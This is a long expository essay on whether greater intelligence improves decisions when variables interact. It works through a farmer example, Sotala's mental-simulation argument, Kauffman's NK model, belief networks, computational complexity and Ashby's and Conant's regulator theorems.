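# Whether greater intelligence yields better decisions when outcomes depend on many interrelated variables

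## The claim and what it assumes

Many decisions depend on interrelated variables, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the values of others. A drug that helps most patients can harm those who take a second drug, and a tax cut has different effects in a boom and in a recession. Psychologists, decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether a more intelligent decider, human or machine, chooses better in such cases. Some argue that it does, because it can track a larger network of factors and so see consequences that a less intelligent one misses. As early evidence, they cite expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' knowledge and give advice in one domain.

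Take a farmer with two settings to choose, each of them 0 or 1. Setting A is the seed (0 for the old variety, 1 for the new) and setting B is the watering schedule (0 for the old one, 1 for the new). The new seed needs more water than the old schedule supplies, and the new schedule drowns the old seed. Her profit looks like this:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A = 1 | 2 | 9 |

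She starts with the old seed and the old schedule, earning 5. Changing either one alone lowers her profit to 2, so if she tries one change at a time and keeps it only when profit rises, she stays at 5. A neighbour who compares all four combinations picks the new seed with the new schedule and earns 9.

An interaction is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted by adding up the variables' separate effects. Here each change alone lowers profit by 3, so addition predicts a profit of 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 for making both. The actual profit is 9, so the interaction is 10. This is larger than any profit in the table, which is why a method that ignores it does so badly.

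Profit is the evaluation criterion in this example, the standard that ultimately determines how good an outcome is. In spring, the farmer cannot know next autumn's profit, so she has only a score, an estimate of the criterion that she can compute now but that may be wrong. Deliberation is further computation, before she acts, on information she already has. Comparing the four entries is deliberation, but planting a test plot is not, because it brings in new information.

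Decision quality means how good the chosen option is by a stated criterion, on average over the situations the decider faces. The advantage of one method over another can depend on which situations are averaged. From the old seed and old schedule, joint comparison yields 9 and single changes yield 5. But suppose that farmers start from each of the four combinations equally often, and that each makes the better of the two possible single changes if it is an improvement. Three of the four starting points then lead to 9 and the fourth to 5, so single changes average 8 and the advantage of joint comparison shrinks from 4 to 1.

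### The argument from mental simulation

Kaj Sotala gives a detailed version of the argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He starts with the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then recasts it as skill at learning, from few observations, which actions will best serve one's goals. This makes better decisions more or less part of what intelligence means, so the testable claims must be in his account of where the skill comes from.

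That account has two parts, a stock of learned patterns and an ability to run mental simulations with them. It relies on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of how experienced people make decisions in the field. His report for the US Army, *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997), describes interviews with fireground commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents, covering 156 decision points. The commanders made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute, and they reported that they were not comparing options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of the typical response, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they found a flaw, they tried to fix it, and they turned to the next most typical response only if that failed.

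At the imagining step, the commander has to picture how several variables affect one another. Klein's *Sources of Power*, from the late 1990s, reports that these mental simulations were not very elaborate. Each had "a maximum of three moving parts" and had to do its job in six steps. Collins's review of the book, *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, states the limit less strictly, as rarely more than three factors. Klein attributes the limit to working memory, the small store of information kept in mind for immediate use, and adds that people struggle when a puzzle has too many parts that affect each other. These figures are a rule of thumb from field research, and laboratory psychologists have measured the limit more directly.

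People can also work around this limit. They treat a familiar sequence of steps as one step, or they write things down and draw diagrams. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) describes another strategy, called *just in time*, in which people build a reduced representation of a scene instead of simulating all of it. That account fitted people's behaviour better than rival models did in a grid-world planning task and a physical reasoning task. So people who can consider only three factors at a time may still consider more than three over the course of a decision.

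Sotala infers from Klein's limit that an AI system with a larger working memory could run much more detailed simulations, and so predict better. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, but he expects that flexibly combining diverse models in one simulation would take considerably more memory and computing power. He contrasts such simulations with the reasoning of a superforecaster, one of the most accurate participants in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who predicted whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014. The forecaster weighed the country's large reserves against its need to fund social spending, considered that its rulers might think cuts futile, and concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right. Sotala takes the vague phrase as a sign that even this forecaster could not run a full simulation, in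 which the factors influence each other by explicit rules that he could inspect and correct afterwards.

Sotala then qualifies the argument, writing that predictions may improve greatly without a large increase in the number of variables considered. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

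His other example, from Klein, is a professor who used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to forecast how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two and could not build a simulation. According to the 2016 preprint of Sotala's paper, the professor forecast that unemployment would rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly than that, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. Adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might have improved the model considerably.

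Sotala takes this as a sign that machines could easily overtake people, since modest increases in simulation size might bring drastic gains. It gives less support to the claim that tracking a large network is what makes decisions better. The professor outperformed the other experts using only one more variable than they did, and he also knew how his three variables affected one another. The evidence is also slight, consisting of one anecdote and a guess about how many factors the superforecasters used.

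### Five premises

To get from a larger working memory to better decisions, the argument needs all of the following.

1. **The domain contains interactions that matter.** They have to change which option a simpler method would end up with. This premise is false where effects just add up, and it is also false where interactions exist but do no harm. Change the farmer's four profits to 5, 6, 6 and 9. Addition predicts 7 for making both changes, so an interaction of 2 remains, yet single changes now climb from 5 to 6 to 9 and the neighbour gains nothing by thinking about both at once.

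2. **The decider can learn the interactions.** Learning takes enough cases and honest feedback. Sotala, drawing on a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, contrasts weather forecasters, who face the same task again and again and soon find out whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, whose tasks may each be unique and who may never find out. Where the premise fails, a wider view can do damage. Suppose the neighbour believes that both changes together yield 9 and the truth is 1. He falls to 1, while the farmer who tries one change at a time stays at 5.

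3. **The decider can compute with them in time to act.** Two on-off settings give four combinations and twenty give more than a million. The premise is false if the combinations outrun the available computation and the problem has no structure that offers a shortcut. It is also false if the deadline comes first, as it would for a commander with less than a minute.

4. **The world is predictable enough.** Certainty is not necessary. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala cites, count poker as highly uncertain and still a game in which the best moves reliably improve a player's chances. The premise fails when the outcome lies so far ahead that errors have swamped the forecast. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in the preprint, holds that past such a point more computing power does not help "because uncertainty dominates".

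5. **The decider has the evaluation criterion.** This is false if nobody has settled what counts as a good outcome, or if the score rewards something else. Klein observes that people with ill-defined goals have to work out what they want while they are already pursuing it. A decider who can trace every consequence of a policy still needs to know which consequences to prefer.

Even if all five hold, the size of the benefit depends on how much room for improvement the less intelligent mind has. Sotala replies to sceptics such as Lawrence that a limit on prediction does not mean that humans are near it. That is correct, but it does not show that they are far from it either, and the distance presumably differs between chess and a national economy. A fair comparison would also be with people who use computers, since people already use those models with tens of thousands of variables.

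### More of what?

So far, "greater intelligence" could mean several things. The more intelligent decision-maker might consider more variables at once, like the neighbour who looks at both settings together. It might have a better model, with the right number in the bottom corner of the table because it understands how the seed responds to water. It might do more computation with the same model, working through more combinations or more future seasons. Or it might have more information, such as a soil test that nobody else ordered.

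An earlier paper, Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, already pulls some of these apart. Faster hardware lets a mind think the same thoughts sooner. Extra processors working in parallel are different, because of a formula called Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

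When *f*, the fraction of a program that can run in parallel, is 0.9, a thousand processors make the program slightly less than ten times faster. Sotala suggests that the extra capacity could instead act like a larger working memory, letting a mind take more into account in each decision. Better algorithms also increase effective computing power. Performance on one production-planning benchmark improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

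Evidence of one of these advantages is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Sotala's main illustration of many-factor thinking is Bill Flack, a superforecaster who had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first gathered more information by reading up on polonium testing to learn whether traces could survive in a body for years. He then listed the ways polonium could have got there: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies might have, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each possibility made a positive test more likely, so he could research them one by one and combine the results. Although this was careful work with many factors, very little of it required him to hold interacting factors in mind together.

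Working memory is ambiguous in the same way. Sotala warns that it is not like a computer's memory, which an engineer can enlarge by adding chips. People's working memory may differ partly because some are better at telling relevant information from irrelevant, which is closer to having a better model than to having more capacity. A clean test of the original claim would vary only the number of variables the decider can consider together, and hold the model, the computation and the information fixed.

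### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the phrase "greater intelligence". They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But there are many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be strong in some and weak in others. To rank systems on one scale, someone has to sort the tasks into types and give each type a weight. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. Legg and Hutter supply a weighting, a mathematical distribution over all possible environments, but on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view it would be one choice among many.

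Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes mixes superhuman insight with surprising errors inside a single domain. Their example is image classifiers, which identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions but can mislabel a picture after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has broad ability.

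Supporters of the claim about interrelated variables can answer this objection by confining the claim to one domain at a time. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats intelligence this way. To say that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is smarter than you at chess is to predict that he will beat you, probably even if he starts without a rook. That comparison doesn't need a universal scale. Supporters also don't need to decide how much weight each task gets if one mind does better than another on every task in question, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it likely that humans will keep some strengths that machines lack.

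If the claim is confined to one domain, a program's success at chess, where fixed rules determine how every piece affects the others, is no longer evidence that it would manage an economy well. Even within one domain, decision quality is an average, so one large error can outweigh many good decisions. An adviser who earns 9 on each of ninety-nine farms and loses 500 on the hundredth averages 3.91 per farm, which is worse than the 5 a farmer earns by changing nothing.

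## How dependence between variables makes a decision harder

The farmer's two settings interact so strongly that changing one at a time leaves her at 5 when 9 is available. Larger decisions can contain many such traps, and the number of traps depends on how many other variables each variable interacts with. In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues built a model that lets a researcher vary the number of interactions per variable directly.

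### Counting the traps

The NK model is named after its two parameters. Kauffman and Johnsen define N as the number of genes in a genotype, or of traits in an organism, and K as the number of other genes or traits that affect what each one contributes to fitness. The mathematics isn't specific to biology, so the components can also be a farmer's settings, with profit in place of fitness. A researcher builds one case as follows.

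1. Take N components, each either 0 or 1, and give every component K others as partners.
2. List the 2^(K+1) combinations that a component and its partners can form. For each combination, draw a random number between 0 and 1, which is what the component contributes in that combination.
3. Define an option as a full choice of all N states, and its value as the average of the N contributions.

With N = 10 and K = 2, each component has a list of eight numbers, so 80 numbers determine the values of all 1,024 options. An option is a local peak if changing any one component lowers its value. The farmer's old seed with the old schedule is a local peak, and the new seed with the new schedule is a higher one.

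If K = 0, the components don't affect each other, so each one has a better state and a worse state regardless of the others. A decider who improves one component at a time therefore reaches the best option in at most N changes, with no other peaks to get stuck on.

If K = N − 1, every component affects every other. Changing one component replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so an option's value has nothing to do with the values of its neighbours. An option has N neighbours that differ from it in one component, and it is a peak if it is the highest of these N + 1 options. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks, which *Local Optima Networks* (2014) also gives, is

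2^N / (N + 1).

For N = 10 that is 1,024/11, or about 93, and for N = 20 it is nearly 50,000. There can be many peaks even when there are few links between variables. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) cites proofs that the number of peaks grows exponentially with N in some special cases, including one with K = 1.

By the same reasoning, a decider faces fewer traps if she can change several components at once. If she can change one or two, she can reach 55 alternatives from any option (10 by changing one component and 45 by changing two), and an option is a trap only if it is better than all of them. The expected number of traps falls to 1,024/56, or about 18. The table extends the calculation for N = 10 and K = 9, and adds the average value of the remaining peaks.

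| Components she can change at once | Alternatives to compare at each step | Expected number of peaks | Average value of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93 | 0.64 |
| 1 or 2 | 55 | 18 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 3 | 175 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Any number | 1,023 | 1 | 0.78 |

An option picked at random has an average value of 0.5, so the average single-change peak captures about half of the possible gain. Also considering changes to pairs of variables raises this to nearly three quarters, but each further improvement takes many more comparisons. Climbing by single changes from several random starting points and keeping the best result is another way to avoid getting stuck at a low peak, and it takes less work.

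In this fully linked case, understanding the system better does not help, because the values are independent random numbers. Someone who knew 1,023 of them could not predict the last one and could only check more options. At K = 0, understanding is unnecessary because the simplest method already succeeds. Understanding how the variables interact should therefore help most between these extremes, where there are traps but also patterns. One such pattern, according to *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007), is that the highest peaks share many settings when K is small. A decider who has found one good option then has a hint about where to look for a better one.

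Dense links also lower the peaks as a system grows. When every variable depends on all the others (K = N − 1), the average height of a single-change peak falls from 0.64 at N = 10 to about 0.57 at N = 100, because averages of many random numbers cluster around 0.5. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* reports that Kauffman called this the "complexity catastrophe" and that large systems avoid it if K stays small.

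### When the links are mostly local

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems are near-decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. One of his examples was a building whose rooms contain several cubicles each. Heat moves quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly through the walls between rooms. Each room therefore soon settles to its own temperature, almost regardless of the others, and over a longer period the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures.

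In the simplest version, each component interacts only with the others in its own group, or block. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) analyses an NK model of this sort. The whole system is at a peak exactly when every block is at a peak, and the best option overall combines the best option for each block.

Suppose a system has 100 components, each with two settings, divided into 20 independent blocks of five. Each block has 32 combinations, so a decider who works through the blocks one at a time examines 640 combinations and is certain to find the best option. Comparing whole options would mean examining 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. Someone who can think about five components at once therefore does as well here as someone who can think about a hundred. Yet the system has about 350 trillion local peaks, and a decider who changes one component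 at a time will almost certainly get stuck on one that isn't the best. A decision can therefore have many local peaks without requiring someone who can think about many components at once.

Weak links between groups of variables can often be ignored without loss. Suppose the farmer has two fields, each with the profits in her original table, and one well that serves both. If both fields use the new watering schedule, the well runs low and she loses *c*. If she decides on each field separately, she uses the new seed and new schedule in both and earns 18 − *c*. Her best alternative is to leave one field as it was, which earns 9 + 5 = 14. Ignoring the well therefore loses her money only if *c* is more than 4.

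Many weak interactions can add up to a large loss. Suppose she has 20 fields, and each pair of fields on the new schedule costs her only 0.5. If she converts all of them because each looks better on its own, she earns 180 and loses 95 over the 190 pairs, leaving 85. She would have made 100 by changing nothing, and 118 with the best plan, which is to convert eight or nine fields. She doesn't need to track 190 interactions to find that plan, because the loss depends only on how many fields use the new schedule, a single number like the average temperature of Simon's rooms.

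If most important systems are like this, a decision-maker of modest intelligence can solve the parts separately, track a few totals, and lose little, provided they know where the boundaries between the parts are. Someone who draws those boundaries in the wrong place, say by choosing all the seeds first and the watering schedules afterwards, separates variables that interact strongly and faces the farmer's problem again. Greater intelligence might help more with finding the right division than with holding the whole network in mind.

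### Belief networks

Local links also save work when the variables are uncertain events that the decider can't control. A belief network is a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on which, with a probability table for each variable. Suppose the farmer cares about five possible events: a dry spring (D), a low reservoir (R), a watering ban (B), an insect outbreak (I) and a poor harvest (H). There are 32 combinations of these events occurring or not, so a full description takes 31 probabilities, and the 32nd follows because all of them sum to 1.

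Now suppose that a dry spring affects the reservoir and the insects, that the reservoir level affects whether there is a ban, and that the ban and the insects affect the harvest. If those are the only direct links, the probability of any combination is a product of small pieces:

P(D, R, B, I, H) = P(D) × P(R | D) × P(B | R) × P(I | D) × P(H | B, I)

The vertical bar means "given". P(D) takes one number. P(R | D) takes two, one for dry springs and one for other springs. P(B | R) and P(I | D) also take two each, and P(H | B, I) takes four. The total is 11, compared with 31 for a full description. With 20 such variables, each depending directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 80 numbers, while a full description needs 1,048,575. Learning fewer numbers also requires fewer cases. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, put a belief network to practical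 use.

The reduction comes from conditional independence, which means that two variables give no more information about each other once a third is known. A dry spring makes a ban more likely only because it lowers the reservoir. Once the farmer knows the reservoir's level, knowing how dry the spring was doesn't change her estimate of how likely a ban is.

Calculations get easier too. Suppose the chance of a dry spring is 0.3, and the reservoir runs low after 80% of dry springs and 10% of others. The chance of a low reservoir is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If a ban follows 90% of the time when the reservoir is low and never otherwise, the chance of a ban is 0.31 × 0.9, or about 0.28. Once the farmer has the chance of a low reservoir, calculating the chance of a ban doesn't require the spring figures.

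The harvest takes slightly more work to calculate. The ban and the insects both depend on the weather, so they tend to occur together, and she has to keep a table of their four joint probabilities. In a densely linked network, removing one variable requires a joint table for all the variables linked to it, and these tables can become very large. A table for 30 on-off variables has more than a billion entries. Exact inference, or computing such probabilities without approximation, is therefore easy in a sparse network like the farmer's but can become infeasible in a dense one.

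### How hard the exact answer is

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly computing time grows with its size. They call a method efficient if its time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can answer. NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for all of NP. Problems at least this hard, whether or not they are in NP, are called NP-hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard in general.

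For the NK model, the yes-or-no question is whether any option has a value of at least *V*. Edward Weinberger, in *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, found that how hard this question is depends on the version of the model. Wright, Thompson and Zhang (2000) showed that if each component's partners can be anywhere in the system, the problem is NP-complete for K = 2 and above but can be solved efficiently for K = 1. They also gave a method that takes time polynomial in N when the partners are always the nearest components in a row.

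The reason is easiest to see when K = 2 and the components form a line, with each depending on the two before it. A decider can work along the line and keep only the best total so far for each of the four possible states of the last two components, because earlier components don't affect the contributions still to be added. This takes about 800 additions for 100 components, or about 3,200 if the line closes into a ring and she has to repeat the procedure for each possible starting state.

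Both versions have the same number of links per component, and *Local Optima Networks* reports no significant difference between them in the average number of peaks, so they look alike to a decider who changes one thing at a time. They differ in how the links are laid out, and a decider has to understand that layout to take advantage of it. This is better evidence for the value of intelligence than the fully linked case, because someone who sees the pattern finds the best of 2^100 options with a few thousand additions, while a simpler decider gets stuck on a local peak. But the gain comes from a better method, which never requires looking at more than a few components together.

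NP-completeness implies that no efficient method exists only if P and NP are different classes, which nobody had proved by December 2026, although AI systems had settled many related questions that year. On 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought the answer closer. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, doesn't settle P versus NP either. It concerns computations built from additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary computation, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

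One result from October bears on how much harder dependence between variables makes a decision. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to find values for on-off variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The exponential-time hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. It won't help with real instances of 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every combination unless the variables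 and conditions number at least 2^131071, far more than any computer could store.

### Whether exponential cost caps what intelligence can gain

These results suggest an objection to the idea that greater intelligence leads to better decisions in large networks. Suppose a decider has to check every combination of on-off variables and has time to do so for 30 variables. With a million times as much computing power, it could handle only 50, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

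The writer Ramez Naam uses the difficulty of modelling molecules to argue against a rapid rise to superintelligence. He says that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues similarly that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can work on them need not fear for their jobs.

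The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He first says that the objection has to assume that most important tasks belong to the hard classes, and that anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent handles problems only slightly larger than everyone else's. It also has to assume that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, even in the long run. He thinks each of these assumptions is doubtful or false.

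One of his replies is that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two deciders' running times can grow at the same rate even if one decider is thousands of times faster, thanks to better code or specialised hardware. This reply is weak for truly exponential problems, as the step from 30 variables to 50 shows, but much stronger where running time grows as a power of the problem's size. If running time grows as *n*², a million times the computing power can handle a problem a thousand times as large in the same time.

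Another reply is that a clever agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. The farmer could dig a second well so that her two fields no longer interact and she can plan each one separately. This is a convincing use for intelligence, and people often do the same when they build machines from separate modules or divide a company into departments. But it supports a different claim from the one about tracking larger networks, because the benefit comes from having fewer interactions to track.

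His most important reply is that NP-hardness concerns finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which practical problems seldom require. People have found the exact shortest tour for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Gwern also cites a planning program that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a problem like 3-SAT with nearly 20 million variables and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Fortnow similarly writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from codebreaking, examples of real-world problems that would still need P = NP are running out.

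Even finding an approximate answer can be hard. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the unique games conjecture. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard fast method does. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference in belief networks is also NP-hard in general. But these results too concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to do better on every instance, but leave open how well a good method does on the instances people actually meet.

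So the objection fails as a general ceiling. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, and that a machine would only need better rules of thumb than ours to outdo us. Gwern says that any one of his replies destroys the argument, and he is right about the argument as he reconstructs it, since it needs all of its premises. But refuting a premise doesn't show how large the advantage is, and he accepts that setting real limits would take a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

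Where approximation works well, greater intelligence has less to add. If software that anyone can run finds a tour within 0.05% of the shortest, a superintelligence could shorten that tour by at most 0.05%. Its advantage would have to come from problems where approximations that take little computing are poor, or from a better understanding of what the tour is for.

Gwern answers that small advantages can have large effects. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% gains a lot if its profit margin is only a few per cent. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game against him. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

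A small edge in decision-making produces a large advantage when there is a rival to beat, or when many similar decisions let the edge accumulate while luck averages out. Chess meets both conditions, and shipping comes close. A government deciding once whether to adopt another country's currency meets neither, so a choice that is 1% better is worth only 1% more. Errors also compound, so someone who repeats the same kind of decision for years with a slightly wrong model of how the variables interact falls further and further behind.

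## Why good control requires a model of the system

A wrong model of how variables interact can ruin a decision, but an agent might do well with no model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and acting, without storing a description of its surroundings. Several theorems bear on whether he was right, because they show what an agent must contain if it performs well.

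### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Suppose the farmer wants her soil to get the same amount of water every week. Rain brings 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres, and her pump either stays off or adds 1 centimetre. The total water, in centimetres, is then:

| Rain | Pump off | Pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

She cannot hold the total at one value. Each column contains four different totals, so using the same setting in two kinds of week gives two different results. The best she can do is run the pump when the rain is 0 or 2, which gives totals of 1, 1, 3 and 3. With a pump that could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres, she could reach exactly 3 every week.

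The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated the general rule in 1956 and called it the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different possibilities, here measured in bits, so that four kinds of week count as 2 bits and two pump settings as 1. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

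where D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. With the on-off pump, at least 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 bit of variation remains. A drain that carried off all rain above 1 centimetre would leave only two kinds of week, making K equal to 1, and the on-off pump could then hold the total at 1 centimetre.

A regulator needs information as well as responses. Suppose the farmer buys the pump with four settings, but she can learn from her forecast only whether at least 2 centimetres of rain will fall. She has to treat 0 and 1 alike, and 2 and 3 alike, so she again ends up with two different totals. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected his law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel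 can remove.

The law follows from counting. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The law is also about keeping outcomes steady, which may not be the goal. If all four kinds of week are equally common and the farmer wants totals as close to 3 as possible, she should run the on-off pump in every week except the wettest. The totals are then 1, 2, 3 and 3, with an average shortfall of 0.75 instead of 1, although they vary more.

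### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which concluded that making a model is necessary for good regulation. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

In the good regulator theorem, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the outcomes. John Wentworth reconstructs the proof in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces an outcome of 1 and sometimes an outcome of 3. If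 3 is more common overall, always producing 3 in that state would concentrate the probability further and lower the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes in the same state. It might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but that would be needlessly complex. The simplest optimal regulator has one response for each state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

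Now suppose the farmer fits her larger pump with a float valve, which lets water in until the total reaches 3 centimetres. The valve adds 3 centimetres in a dry week, 2 after 1 centimetre of rain, and so on. The amount it adds depends only on the rain, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the valve is a model of the weather. Wentworth objects that the theorem only makes such a regulator equivalent to one that first computes the state and then selects a response, which doesn't imply that the regulator computes anything. A device that merely copies its input also counts as a model, as does one that always gives the same response, if that response is optimal. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state.

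*thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the theorem correct but trivial, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that, despite the original paper's title, the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. The 2025 paper proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model in that version can be trivial, and it depends on how an observer describes the regulator, not on the regulator alone.

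### A regulator that must remember before it knows the task

In Wentworth's main repair, the regulator makes an observation, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which task it faces. Storing information uses resources, so the summary should contain as little as possible without making any later decision worse.

Suppose the farmer studies the weather records in autumn and finds that the chance of a dry summer is 20%, 40% or 70%, depending on the year. In spring an insurer will offer to cover the loss of 100 that a dry summer would cause. If the premium is always 50, she should buy at 70% and refuse at 20% or 40%, so in autumn she only needs to write down "buy" or "refuse". But if the premium might be either 50 or 30, she also has to tell 20% from 40%, because at a premium of 30 she should buy at 40% and refuse at 20%. She must then write down which of the three probabilities she found,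 but not the records that led her to it.

Wentworth proves this in general. If two observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, and some possible task calls for different actions after each, an optimal regulator's summary of its observations must distinguish them. The smallest adequate summary merges observations that imply the same probabilities, so it corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the system's states given what the regulator has observed. This summary deserves the name "model" far better than the float valve does, because the regulator has to store the information before the task is revealed.

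The theorem assumes that the regulator decides optimally, receives information in stages, and stores as little of it as possible, and that the later tasks vary enough for every difference in probability to matter. Few real decision-makers decide optimally or store the bare minimum. The stored summary also needs to cover only what the tasks depend on. For the farmer whose 20 fields share a well, that could be just the number of fields on the new schedule.

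### Coping with changed conditions

Probabilities alone don't show what causes what. Low reservoirs and watering bans tend to occur together, and a table of how often they do would look the same whether low reservoirs led to bans or bans emptied reservoirs. The difference matters when someone intervenes, because filling the reservoir from tankers makes a ban less likely only if the water level influences the decision to impose one.

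Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that coping with such interventions requires a causal model, a belief network whose links run from causes to effects. Their agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect its environment, as when a farmer picks a crop without changing the weather. An intervention sets one or more variables to new values, which may be chosen at random with known probabilities. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. If it still decides optimally after every possible intervention, its decisions almost always determine the full causal network for the variables that influence its utility, including variables it never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much profits vary but not their average.

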